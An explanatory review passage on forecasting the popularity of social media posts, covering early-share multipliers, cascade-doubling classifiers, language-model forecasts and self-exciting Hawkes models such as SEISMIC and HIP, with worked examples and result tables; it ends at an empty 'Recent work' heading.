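The Music Lab experiment doesn't measure how much luck contributes to popularity on a social platform. The researchers chose unknown bands, which removed differences in reputation, the most useful predictor on Twitter. They also left out advertising, reviews and conversations between friends, and they expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment.

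### Language models as advance forecasters

Large language models can read a post and describe its subject, likely audience and tone, so they might supply some of the information about content that the Twitter studies lacked.

*Forecasting the Buzz* studied 7,532 hashtags that trended on Weibo between September and November 2024. The forecasts used each hashtag's text and posting time, without any early views, and were tested on the most recent fifth of the data. Three language models were given a few examples and asked to predict the logarithm of the view count. The rank correlation between their predictions and the actual views was between 0.02 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.33 using a numerical summary of the same text.

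The language models were more useful when the researchers had them write explanations of how a hashtag's topic, audience and timing would affect its popularity, then added these to the text that CatBoost used. With explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, the correlation rose to 0.39, but the typical error hardly changed, at a factor of about 2.8. Explanations from a small open model, Llama3-8B, helped CatBoost less and slightly worsened the forecasts of another standard method.

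These correlations can't be compared with the R² values from Twitter, because the sample included only hashtags that had already trended and the forecaster knew nothing about who had posted them. The language models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their poor numerical predictions don't show what a current model could do.

In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) used Google's Gemini to label the images and text of 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities, about 5% of which counted as viral. Models that used only content levelled off at low scores, a limit the researchers call a "content ceiling". Their best model made early-observation forecasts, using the votes and comments a meme received soon after posting. It scored 0.43 after 30 minutes and 0.80 after seven hours on a precision-based measure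 where guessing scores about 0.05. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar contrast on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, where the speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the predictability.

### Adding information about current trends

A post about an election may do better in the week of the vote than a month later. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to capture this effect of timing with Wikipedia page views. They collected 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023. A post counted as viral if its votes and comments put it in the top tenth of its community and it had a score of at least 100. For each day, they listed the 512 Wikipedia articles with the largest sudden increases in readers over the previous week, and trained a neural network to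 identify which of these topics were relevant to a post.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text, community, posting time and other basic details | 0.828 |
| The same, with the year | 0.834 |
| The same, with Wikipedia trends but no year | 0.832 |
| The same, with both | 0.836 |

The model used no early votes or comments. Most of the small improvement came from including the year, because typical engagement changed between 2021 and 2023. With the year included, trends added only about 0.002.

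The AUC of 0.83 without any information about the author is hard to compare with the Twitter results for content, which look much weaker, because the tasks differ greatly. Somvanshi and colleagues ranked posts by how likely they were to reach the top tenth, while Martin and colleagues forecast their sizes. Somvanshi and colleagues also split their posts at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from posts published on the same day as the test posts or even later. They chose this split to learn whether a post's fit with current interests was related to its success. A forecaster at the start of a new year would have no examples from that year.

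### Higher scores on easier tests

Some recent R² values are well above 0.48. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, report 0.82 for 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands. They forecast the logarithm of a weighted total of reactions, comments and shares, using text, images, timing and how far each post departed from the brand's usual style. A model given only the brand's identity reached 0.69. Most of the score therefore came from differences between brands, as in the Twitter studies, although the details of the posts explained about 40% of the remaining variance. Singh and colleagues also split the posts into training and test sets at random, so the model could learn a brand's typical engagement from posts published after the ones it had to forecast.

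de Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia (2026), in *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram*, appear to have found a much larger role for content. They deliberately withheld follower counts and past performance, and used no early reactions. R² for the logarithm of likes was 0.40, and a numerical summary of the caption and hashtags reached 0.32 by itself. But a caption can reveal who wrote it, for example through a brand name or a habitual hashtag. Posts from the same account could appear in both the training data and the test, so the model could learn to recognise an account and predict its usual number of likes. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are an upper bound for accounts the model has not seen.

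Their results by type of account suggest that this matters. They drew up to 50,000 posts of each type, which was nearly every post for the rare types and a tiny fraction for the common ones. The more completely they sampled a type, the more often a test post would have had other posts from the same account in the training data.

| Type of account | Posts available | Approximate share sampled | R² for likes |
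|---|---|---|---|
| Creative works | 39,285 | 100% | 0.74 |
| Events | 52,007 | 96% | 0.74 |
| Products | 100,818 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Buildings and places | 150,227 | 33% | 0.58 |
| Organisations, cities and countries | 7,091,177 | 0.7% | 0.44 |
| People | 8,255,603 | 0.6% | 0.33 |

R² falls as the sampled share falls. De Sousa Lima and Goussevskaia attribute the differences to the types of account. That may be part of the explanation, but finding out would require testing on accounts that were not in the training data. Among people with more than a million followers, R² was only 0.21.

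These studies don't show whether the ceiling from 2016 has moved. Those with higher R² values forecast logarithms, tested on randomly selected posts and covered a single industry or sponsored content. The hashtag study did test on later items, but its best forecasts ranked them only roughly correctly. To settle this, researchers would need to test current language models on all the posts from a later week, including the failures, and measure how much the models improve forecasts based on the author's past success.

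## How much do the first shares reveal?

Once people start to vote for a story or share a photo, a forecaster can count and time their reactions. Simply multiplying the count so far by a fixed number predicts later popularity surprisingly well.

### Multiplying an early count

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, calculated such multipliers for Digg and YouTube. Digg users submitted links, mostly to news, and voted for the ones they liked. The site moved about 7% of submissions to its front page, and the researchers studied only those stories, using votes from the second half of 2007. For YouTube, they chose 7,146 videos from the "recently added" list on one day in April 2008 and recorded their views daily.

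They compared each item's early count with its count after 30 days. The relationship was much closer for logarithms than for raw counts. After about five days on YouTube, the correlation between early and final views was 0.7 for raw counts and 0.92 for logarithms. A straight line with a slope of 1 fitted the logarithms well, which gives the formula

ln N(t₂) = ln N(t₁) + ln r(t₁, t₂) + ξ.

N(t) is an item's popularity at time t, r is a growth multiplier that is the same for every item on the site, and ξ is a random error that averages zero. Because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, the forecast is r times the early count. The error also multiplies the count, so forecasts for large and small items tend to be wrong by similar percentages.

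Digg was much busier by day than by night. A story promoted to the front page at noon got about 400 votes in its first two hours, compared with about 200 for one promoted at midnight. Szabo and Huberman corrected for this by measuring time in votes. Their "digg hour" was the time users took to cast 5,478 votes on promoted stories, which was the average number per hour.

The multiplier from the first digg hour to day 30 was 5.92, so a story with 100 votes after that hour should end up with about 592. On YouTube, the multiplier from day 7 to day 30 was 2.13, so a video with 1,000 views after a week should have about 2,130 after a month. If ξ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the Digg stories with 100 early votes would finish within a factor of 1.65 of the forecast, between 359 and 976 votes.

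The best multiplier depends on which errors the forecaster most wants to avoid. Suppose two earlier stories had the same early count, and one grew fourfold and the other eightfold. The line through the logarithms gives a multiplier of 5.7. The ordinary average, 6, gives the smallest squared error in votes. A multiplier of 4.8 gives the smallest squared error when each error is measured as a percentage of the final count. It is lower because overestimating a story that stays small produces a large percentage error. In Szabo and Huberman's tests, the multiplier designed for percentage errors did best by that measure on both sites.

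The forecasts came within about 10% of the final count after two hours on Digg, but only after ten days on YouTube. The Digg forecasts became accurate sooner largely because Digg stories, many of them about breaking news, got nearly all their votes within a day or so, whereas people kept finding YouTube videos through search. Even on YouTube, a multiplier of 2.13 implies that a typical video already had 47% of its day-30 views by day 7.

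About 11% of Digg stories received most of their votes in the first hour and then stalled. Szabo and Huberman left these stories out of their later calculations, but they identified them by comparing early votes with final votes. A forecaster using the 5.92 multiplier after one hour could not have made that comparison, and would have greatly overestimated the final votes for about one story in nine.

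### Will a cascade double?

In a 2014 study, Cheng and colleagues tried to predict whether a Facebook photo with k reshares would pass the median final size of all photos that reached k. That median is about 2k, and random guessing is right half the time.

If cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent α, a cascade has the same chance of doubling at every size, (1/2)^(α−1). With an exponent of 2, half of the photos that reach five reshares go on to reach ten, and half of those go on to reach 20. If forecasts are more accurate for larger cascades, the reason can't be that larger cascades double more or less often than smaller ones.

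The main test used 150,572 public photos uploaded in June 2013, which people reshared a total of 9.2 million times within 28 days. Cheng and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from each photo's first five reshares whether it would reach the median size of ten. This method gives each measurement a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | AUC |
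|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% | 0.877 |
| Timing of reshares and views | 78.0% | 0.870 |
| People who reshared the photo | 73.0% | 0.797 |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% | 0.794 |
| Shape of the cascade and links between the people in it | 67.1% | 0.735 |
| Original poster | 63.7% | 0.707 |
| Photo and caption | 55.8% | 0.582 |

The timing measures included the gaps between reshares, whether those gaps were getting shorter, and how many people saw the photo per unit of time. The best single measure was the average gap between the later reshares, which gave 73% accuracy by itself. Without the timing measures, the other information together still gave an AUC of 0.794.

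Predictions based on a photo's content were barely better than guessing. The researchers used software to estimate whether a photo showed things such as food, a landmark or overlaid text, and they counted emotional and social words in the caption. These are crude measures of appeal. The test also included only photos that had already attracted five reshares, which excluded the dullest uploads. Content may have helped determine which photos reached five reshares, even if it was little help in predicting which of them would double.

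Forecasts were above 80% accurate for photos from pages, the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities, but just under 70% accurate for photos from individual users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because much of a page's cascade comes from a few well-connected accounts. The median page in their data had 73,855 followers, while the median user had 1,042 friends and subscribers.

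When the researchers compared only the largest quarter of cascades with the smallest quarter, the AUC rose to 0.976. This comparison leaves out the photos that finished near the median, which are the hardest to classify. A forecaster has to classify those photos too, because nobody knows which quarter a photo belongs to until it has stopped spreading.

### Why larger cascades are easier to forecast

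Accuracy rose with k. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether a photo with five would get another five, even though the first forecast covers more future growth.

One reason is that more reshares give a better estimate of how fast a photo is spreading. If reshares arrived at random at a steady average rate, the typical error in estimating that rate would be about 45% from five gaps and 20% from 25. Averages over the people involved also become more reliable, and Cheng and colleagues found that measures such as the resharers' average number of friends grew more useful as k increased. Information about the original poster and the content became less useful, while timing remained about equally important. Chance probably matters less too, because one well-connected person can easily bring in five more reshares, but 25 more usually depend on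 many people's decisions.

In the doubling test, the target moves as k grows. Cheng and colleagues also tried a fixed target. They took photos that eventually reached at least 100 reshares and predicted which would pass the median size of that group. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the forecaster saw more of the first 100 reshares. The first reshares were significantly less useful for predicting which cascades would grow large among those of 1,000 to 2,000 reshares than among those of 100 to 200.

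The Music Lab experiment showed that the same song could do well in one group of listeners and badly in another. Facebook allowed a similar comparison, because different people often upload the same picture. Cheng and colleagues found 983 sets of identical photos, with 38,073 cascades in total. Typically, one or a few copies in a set spread widely and the rest hardly spread at all. The researchers drew ten copies from each set and used the beginnings of their cascades to predict which would become the largest. They were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

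The outcome was therefore fairly predictable once people had started to share the picture, even though no analysis of the picture itself could have predicted it. The speed of early spread was again the best predictor. Unlike the songs in Music Lab, however, the copies came from different people with different audiences, so luck did not produce all of the variation.

### How much of the success is speed?

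Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, repeated the median test on four other sites. They counted each item's adopters, the people who "loved" a song on Last.fm, marked a photo as a favourite on Flickr, gave a book at least four stars on Goodreads or tweeted a link on Twitter. The model used data on an item's first five adopters to predict whether the item would be above the median 28 days after its first adoption, or ten days after on Twitter. Accuracy ranged from 73% on Goodreads to 83% on Twitter.

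The time an item took to reach its fifth adopter was enough by itself to give about 97% of the full model's accuracy on every site. Timing patterns also carried over between sites. A model trained on the timing of Flickr photos was 82.3% accurate on Twitter links, as good as one trained on Twitter.

The other measures did not transfer well between sites. For 12 of the 25 that Shulman and colleagues tested, a higher value predicted more popularity on some sites and less on others. For example, more friendships among the first five adopters predicted greater popularity on Flickr but lower popularity on Last.fm. Such measures may describe the habits of a particular site's users, but they don't explain in general how things become popular.

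To remove the effect of speed, the researchers compared only items that had exactly five adopters after the same length of time: one day on Flickr, seven days on Last.fm and 15 days on Goodreads. They had too little data to do this for Twitter. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites, even with all the measures.

This is good evidence that the earlier success depended mainly on speed, but speed may not explain the whole drop. Requiring exactly five adopters excludes obvious successes, such as a book that already has 40 readers after 15 days. The remaining items are more alike, which makes the task harder for any method.

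The original test also gave fast items an advantage that has little to do with their appeal. The 28 days began with the first adoption, so a book that took 15 days to reach five readers had only 13 days left to gain more, while one that took four days had 24. At a steady pace, the slower book would finish with about nine readers and the faster one with 35, so speed would predict final size even if no book ever gained momentum. A test that gave every item the same time after its fifth adopter would remove this advantage without excluding the fastest items.

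### Forecast or extrapolation?

Shulman and colleagues call their models "intellectually unsatisfying" because the main finding is that things that become popular quickly tend to become more popular. This could happen because better items attract people faster, or because of cumulative advantage, in which popularity feeds on itself, for instance when a website displays popular items more prominently.

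An experiment can separate these explanations by changing an item's early popularity at random. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger did this on Reddit in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015). Upvoting randomly chosen posts raised their final scores by 11% on average, and raised their chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by 24.6% compared with the control group. Downvoting lowered final scores by 5%. Because the researchers chose the posts at random, post quality can't explain these differences, so early popularity must partly cause later popularity. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which covers the same experiment and a second one on 128,316 comments, points out that Reddit's ranking takes scores into account. An extra vote may therefore change how many people see a post as well as what they think of it.

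Predicting that a fast-growing cascade will keep growing is extrapolation, but it is still a forecast, because the cascade may stop. Such a forecast is enough for a moderator deciding which of 1,000 spreading posts to check first. It doesn't help a writer decide what to post, since it requires data from after posting. Hofman and colleagues therefore accept early data for detecting popular content but not for explaining success.

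Forecasts based on early shares can also mislead someone who intends to change the number of those shares. If an advertiser pays for five shares of a picture in its first hour, a model trained on ordinary pictures would forecast strong growth, because ordinary pictures shared that quickly usually had an appeal or an audience that led to the shares. The Reddit experiment suggests that the paid shares would have some effect, but the model cannot separate it from the effects of appeal and audience.

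### How long should a forecaster wait?

Dogan and colleagues tested how much a longer observation window improves forecasts of Reddit memes' popularity. They trained their model on posts from 21 March to 15 May 2025 and tested it on posts from the rest of May. The table shows the ROC AUC and the precision-based score, on which guessing scores about 0.05.

| Observation window | ROC AUC | Precision-based score |
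|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 1 hour | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 2 hours | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 3 hours | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 4 hours | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 5 hours | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 6 hours | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 7 hours | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The first extra hour and a half raised the precision-based score by 0.22, and the following five hours raised it by 0.15. Timing's share of the influence on the model's predictions also rose, from 18% after 30 minutes to 58% after seven hours. The combined share for measures of the author, the community and the post's place in Reddit's listings fell from about 60% to 28%.

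In the Facebook doubling test, a photo with more reshares also had a higher target to reach, but the Reddit target stayed the same. A meme counted as viral if a weighted total of its final votes, comments and other measures of engagement was high enough. Early votes are part of the final votes, so a longer observation window includes more of the total being predicted.

The definition of "viral" also helps explain why the author, community and listing measures alone reached an AUC of 0.90 after two hours. Dogan and colleagues divided each post's votes and comments by the number of subscribers to its community. A post in a small community needed far fewer votes to count as viral, so the size of the community helped predict which posts would go viral before anyone had voted.

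Sahu and colleagues found a similar improvement with longer windows in conversations on Reddit's r/Futurology forum. They predicted whether the opening post's final score would exceed the threshold for the top quarter of their training data. The AUC was 0.80 after 30 minutes, 0.87 after 90 minutes and 0.91 after three hours. They also forecast how many people would take part. The typical error fell from a factor of about four, using only the opening post and its context, to a factor of about two after three hours, when most of the posts were still to come.

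In the same study, removing timing from the model raised the error in forecasts of conversation size by 18.7%. Removing the text hardly affected forecasts of a conversation's shape, but it raised the error for the opening post's score by 16.5%. What people write may matter more for approval than for the amount of discussion. Simple measurements of early spread remain useful in newer systems. When Zhu and colleagues removed these measurements and basic account details from their 2026 model, its error rose by about 12%.

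Waiting longer makes a forecast more accurate but leaves less of the item's popularity to predict. *TrendLearner* (Figueiredo, Almeida and colleagues, 2014) describes two YouTube videos. After 300 days, one had received more than 80% of its recorded views and the other only about half. A fixed observation window that suits the second video is therefore too long for the first.

Figueiredo and colleagues set a different window for each video. They first sort past videos into groups whose views rose and fell in similar ways. They then compare a new video's views with each group's typical curve, and make a forecast as soon as one match is sufficiently certain. They judge each forecast by its accuracy and by the proportion of views still to come. An advertiser who waited 300 days for a reliable forecast of the first video would have less than a fifth of its views left to advertise on.

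## How do self-exciting models turn a record of shares into a forecast?

A self-exciting model forecasts popularity from the way a cascade grows. Each share exposes the item to more people, some of whom share it in turn, so a forecaster can calculate how many further shares should follow from those already made. Multipliers and classifiers are based instead on how early popularity related to later popularity for past items.

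The best-known model of this kind is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use the same idea because an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, which can have aftershocks of their own. According to *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a model built this way is still the reference in operational earthquake forecasting.

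### The rate of sharing

Let λ(t) be the rate of sharing at time t, meaning the expected number of shares per hour. O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics*, give the general form of the process:

λ(t) = μ(t) + n Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

The first term, μ(t), is the background rate of shares that no earlier share caused, such as those by people who saw the original post or read about it in the news. The second term adds up the contributions of all earlier shares, which happened at times tᵢ. The function φ, called the memory kernel, describes how the reaction to a share is spread over the following hours or days. Its total over time is 1, so n, the branching number, is the average number of further shares that one share directly causes. If n is zero, only the background rate remains.

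Suppose n is 0.6, the background rate is zero, people take an hour to react on average, and the effect of each share fades exponentially. A new share adds 0.6 shares per hour to the rate. Its contribution falls to 0.22 after one hour and 0.08 after two. If users shared a picture two hours ago, one hour ago and just now, the current rate is 0.08 + 0.22 + 0.6, or 0.9 shares per hour.

The other common choice is a power-law kernel, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, allowing for people who react days later. In simulations by O'Brien and colleagues, an exponential kernel produced fairly steady activity, while a power-law kernel produced long quiet periods followed by bursts of activity. Even a forecaster who knew the exact kernel could not predict when the next share would come, because the model gives only a rate.

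### Why the branching number must be below 1

One share causes n further shares on average, those cause n² more, and those cause n³. The expected number of descendants is therefore

n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n), if n is below 1.

If the branching number n is 0.6, a share eventually leads to 1.5 others on average, and if n is 0.9, it leads to nine. If n is exactly 1, every generation has the same expected size, so the expected total number of shares is infinite. If n is above 1, the generations grow on average. Researchers call a cascade subcritical when n is below 1 and supercritical when it is above 1.

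The branching number n corresponds to the reproduction number in the simulations by Martin and colleagues. A real cascade can be supercritical for a while, but n has to fall eventually because the cascade runs out of people who haven't seen the item or who still find it interesting. A forecaster who estimates n at 1.2 from the first hour knows that the cascade is growing quickly, but can't calculate its final size without also knowing when and how far n will fall.

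### Working out the forecast

Suppose a picture has 100 shares, its branching number is 0.6, and the original post no longer attracts new shares directly. The 100 shares should directly cause 60 others. If 60% of the reaction to them has already happened, 36 of those 60 are already included in the 100, and 24 are still to come. Those 24 will cause shares of their own, so the expected number of further shares is

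24 + 24 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.6² + … = 24/(1 − 0.6) = 60.

The forecast for the final count is 160. With a branching number of 0.9, the same calculation gives 36 direct shares and 36/(1 − 0.9) = 360 in total.

The proportion of the reaction to a share that is still to come depends on the kernel and the share's age. With an exponential kernel and an average delay of one hour, 40% of the reaction to a share made 55 minutes ago is still to come. If the forecaster also expects new shares from outside, perhaps because a newspaper is about to print the picture, each counts as 1/(1 − n) shares once its descendants are included.

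Errors in the branching number n matter much more when n is close to 1. The table repeats the calculation for several values of n. The last column gives the standard deviation due to chance alone for a forecaster who knows n exactly, which is √(A/(1 − n)³), where A is the expected number of direct shares still to come.

| Branching number | Direct shares to come | All further shares | Standard deviation due to chance |
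|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 22 | 49 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 60 | 19 |
| 0.65 | 26 | 74 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 34 | 227 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 360 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 760 | 551 |

A forecaster who estimates 0.65 when the true value is 0.60 expects 74 further shares instead of 60. When the true value is 0.90, overestimating by the same 0.05 more than doubles the forecast, from 360 to 760.

Chance has an even larger effect when a cascade has just begun. O'Brien and colleagues simulated a million discussions that each started with one post and had a branching number of 0.8. The average size approached five posts, as the formula predicts, but the range containing 95% of the discussions was very wide. Such a discussion has a 45% chance, e^(−0.8), of never getting a reply. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the expected size alone is not enough, and they derive a way to calculate the range of likely sizes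 from the times of the posts so far.

### SEISMIC

To use this method on real posts, a forecaster has to estimate the branching number while the cascade is still growing. *SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) did this for Twitter using the time of each retweet and the number of followers of each person who posted or retweeted. It did not need data on who followed whom.

Their model replaces the fixed branching number with the post's infectiousness, p, which is the chance that a follower who receives the post will retweet it. The rate of retweeting is

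λ(t) = p(t) Σ dᵢ φ(t − tᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of followers of the i-th person, starting with the author. The branching number is p multiplied by the average number of followers.

Suppose an author with 15,000 followers posts a link, and 50 people with an average of 100 followers each retweet it. The link has now gone out to 20,000 followers. If half of their reaction has happened, the 50 retweets came from the equivalent of 10,000 followers, so p is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The branching number is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The remaining half should bring 50 more direct retweets, or 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100 more when the retweets they set off are included, for a final count of 150.

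SEISMIC uses a memory kernel to calculate how much of the reaction has happened. Zhao and colleagues estimated the kernel from 15 tweets by users with so many followers that nearly all the retweets probably came from those followers. The rate of reaction was roughly constant for five minutes and then declined as a power law. On this curve, about a fifth of the reaction comes in the first five minutes, more than 40% after the first hour, and about a fifth after the first day.

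A tweet's infectiousness can change, for instance when news becomes stale or a well-known account joins in. The researchers therefore estimated infectiousness from recent activity, giving the most weight to the latest retweets and ignoring those from the first half of the tweet's life so far. An hour after posting, only retweets from the last 30 minutes count. Ignoring the earlier ones also excludes the initial rush, which would make the estimate too high.

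The basic formula assumes that infectiousness stays at its current level. To allow for a later decline, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the forecast of future retweets by a factor chosen using earlier tweets, which was 0.56 after one hour and 0.33 after six. Their description of the method as needing no training is true only of the individual post, because a forecaster moving to another platform would have to estimate the kernel and the correction factors again.

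If the estimated branching number is 1 or more, SEISMIC gives no forecast, because the expected final count is infinite. This happened for 1.8% of tweets after 15 minutes, 1.3% after one hour and 0.7% after six hours. These few tweets can include the ones that matter most. For one tweet about the death of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, the estimate stayed at 1 or more for the first 70 minutes, and the tweet became one of the most retweeted in the test. A moderator could still use the missing forecast as a warning that a tweet is spreading fast.

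The researchers tested SEISMIC on tweets from October 2011, treating each tweet's retweet count after 14 days as final. After ten minutes, the median error was 25% of the final count. After one hour, the median error was 15%, and the error was below 30% for three quarters of tweets and below 62% for 95% of them. SEISMIC's median error was about 30% lower than those of four other methods, including a fixed multiplier like Szabo and Huberman's. The 500 tweets with the highest forecasts after ten minutes included 78 of the 100 that ended up with the most retweets.

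The 15% error was measured only on tweets with at least 50 retweets, which very few tweets reach. It is also a percentage of the final count, including the retweets already seen. If half of a tweet's retweets came in the first hour, a 15% error in the final count would be a 30% error in the retweets still to come.

### Combining the process with chosen features

Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016), in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*, compared self-exciting models with feature-based ones on the same tweets. They also built a Hawkes model with four parameters estimated separately for each cascade, instead of one kernel for all of Twitter. The parameters are the quality of the content, the effect of a user's follower count, and two that describe how quickly people react and then lose interest. Of the three kernel shapes they tried, a power law worked best.

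Two tweets about the death of Leonard Nimoy, the actor who played Mr Spock, show why separate estimates may help. They received 224 and 219 retweets, so a model of the final count alone would treat them as almost identical. The first spread through music accounts with roughly 100,000 to 200,000 followers and took half an hour to reach a quarter of its final size. The second spread among users with at most 412 followers and was over in 12.5 minutes.

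The forecasts from the Hawkes formula tended to be too high, which Mishra and colleagues think may be because posts compete for limited attention. They corrected the forecasts with a random forest, trained on earlier cascades, that multiplies the predicted number of future retweets by a factor suited to each cascade. The feature-based model was another random forest, which used the follower counts and other profile details of the users involved, the gaps between retweets, the number of retweets so far and the users' past success. A hybrid model combined these features with the estimates from the Hawkes process.

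The researchers trained the models on news tweets from the first half of July 2015 and tested them on those from the second half, again using only cascades of at least 50 tweets. The table shows the mean error as a percentage of the final count.

| Model | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEISMIC | 1,516% | 71% | 32% |
| Chosen features | 25% | 22% | 17% |
| Hawkes with correction | 27% | 22% | 17% |
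| Hybrid | 17% | 15% | 11% |

SEISMIC's result after five minutes comes from a few enormous overestimates, which are to be expected when the model divides by 1 − n and n is close to 1. Such errors barely affect the median. In a sample of the 2011 tweets that Zhao and colleagues had used, Mishra and colleagues found a mean error of 51% for SEISMIC after one hour, although the median in the original study was 15%. Their own Hawkes model had a mean error of 30% on this sample. Part of its advantage may come from the random forest, which was trained on many past cascades, so the comparison doesn't show that their description of the spreading process is better.

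After an hour, the hybrid's error was about a third lower than that of either the features or the Hawkes model alone, so the Hawkes estimates contained information that the chosen features missed. However, they added almost nothing to predictions of whether a cascade would double. After 25 tweets, the Hawkes estimates alone gave 66% accuracy, while the features and the hybrid each gave 79%. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 52% of the time. After 50 tweets, accuracy was 70% for the Hawkes estimates, 81% for the features and 82% for the hybrid.

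### Adding promotion from outside

A Hawkes model of a single cascade can't predict a burst of views that begins when a celebrity on another site recommends a video. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Expecting to be HIP* with the Hawkes Intensity Process (HIP), which takes outside promotion as an input.

HIP also solves a practical problem. YouTube published the number of views a video received each day, but not the time of each view. Even with those times, fitting an ordinary Hawkes process becomes very slow for popular videos, because the work grows with the square of the number of events. HIP works with expected daily totals instead. If v(t) is the expected number of views on day t, then

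v(t) = a·s(t) + C Σ v(t − τ)(τ + c)^−(1+θ).

Here s(t) is the amount of promotion on day t, measured by tweets that link to the video or by uses of YouTube's share button, and a is the number of views each promotion brings directly. The sum adds the views that result from earlier views, those of τ = 1, 2, 3 and more days before. C sets the strength of this effect, and c and θ determine how it declines over time. The researchers also included an initial shock and a constant background to account for promotion they couldn't observe.

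The model describes each video by its sensitivity to promotion and the total response that builds up from each initial view. Multiplying the two gives the number of views that one more promotion should eventually bring. This was 598 for one gaming video and practically zero for a teenager's video blog. About 4% of the videos were expected to gain less than one view per thousand promotions. The most popular film and animation videos tended to be especially sensitive to promotion, while the most popular gaming videos tended to have a larger total response to each initial view. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) later used HIP in this way to estimate how many views an average tweet would bring to videos about controversial topics.

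Rizoiu and colleagues fitted the model to the first 90 days of 13,738 videos and forecast the views in the next 30 days. They measured error as the distance between a video's forecast and actual positions in the popularity ranking. The average error was 4.96 percentile points, compared with 6.94 for a linear regression that used the same history of views and shares. For 4,006 videos with a large surge of shares during the forecast period, the average error was 5.11 for the model and 9.24 for the regression.

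Both methods received the actual number of shares for days 91 to 120, which nobody would have known on day 90. They therefore predicted how many views a video would get if it received a given amount of promotion. An advertiser who controls the promotion can use such a prediction, but a moderator would first have to forecast the promotion.

It is also unclear how far the shares come from outside. People usually watch a video before pressing its share button, so a rise in views can cause a rise in shares, and future shares then contain information about future views. The researchers tested whether changes in shares tended to come before or after changes in views, and found no consistent pattern.

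In one of their examples, a video about a brain disorder had 36 shares and 15,687 views in its first 90 days. The fitted model rated it as highly promising, and over the next 30 days it gained 229 shares and 2.42 million views. But its branching number was above 1, and the fitted response to a single initial view was about 7 × 10⁷² views. That figure is useful only as a sign that the video responded strongly to attention. In a blog post about the model, Rizoiu claims more modestly that it can identify what could go viral given enough attention, even if predicting what will go viral proves impossible.

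### Forecasts for any horizon at Meta

The formulas for SEISMIC and for Mishra and colleagues' model give a final count. For ordering a review queue, Haimovich and colleagues also needed forecasts for shorter horizons, and they found a simple way to calculate them with an exponential kernel. Let λ be the current rate of views and h the length of time ahead. The expected number of new views is

(λ/α)(1 − e^(−αh)).

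The rate α is how fast expected viewing declines, counting the views caused by other views. If the reaction to a single view fades at rate β and the branching number is n, then α = β(1 − n), so viewing declines slowly when n is close to 1. If a post is getting 1,000 views an hour and α is 0.1 per hour, it should get 10,000 more views in total, with 4,512 in the next six hours and 9,093 in the next 24.

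The formula helps explain why speed was such a good predictor in the doubling tests. A post should double if λ/α is at least as large as its count so far. When all the posts in a test have the same count, only the current speed, λ, and the rate of decline, α, can distinguish them.

With an exponential kernel, the expected number of future views depends on the past only through the current rate, so the platform doesn't have to process every earlier view. Haimovich and colleagues trained one model to forecast the number of views at a fixed reference horizon, such as one day, and another to forecast α. Both used sets of decision trees and 1,889 measurements of the post, the page that published it and people's reactions. The formula then converts the one-day forecast into a forecast for any other horizon. For training, they calculated α for past posts by dividing 1 by the average time between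 publication and a view. If views came 20 hours after publication on average, α was 1/20 per hour.

Each forecast took the same time for every post, but with a version of SEISMIC adapted to Facebook, the time grew with the number of past events. It was up to 4,000 times longer for posts with millions of events than for posts with a handful.

The researchers tested forecasts of final views on 100,000 posts from October 2020 that moderators had reviewed and left up. The median error was 56.5%, compared with 69.8% for the adapted SEISMIC, and the rank correlation with actual views was 0.82, compared with 0.77. These errors are not comparable with the 15% on Twitter, because the Facebook data included posts with few views and the models forecast views instead of retweets.

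The test of different horizons used 200,000 randomly chosen page posts from November 2019. The best version combined forecasts at six hours, one day and four days. For horizons longer than a day, it was about as accurate as models trained separately for each horizon. Its median error was also 7% lower on average than that of models that took the horizon as an input.

The two trained models relied on different information. Views of the post itself accounted for 53% of the measured importance in forecasting the number of views, but only 26% in forecasting α, which reflects how long people go on viewing a post. The forecast of α depended more on the page that published the post, with the page's characteristics and the views of its other posts accounting for 32% each.

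This timing forecast is limited because the formula's expected rate of views can only decline smoothly. The actual views rose and fell with the time of day, and one post the researchers describe had several bursts, some of them a few days after publication. The formula can spread a total over the coming days, but it can't predict when a second burst will come.

### Recent work

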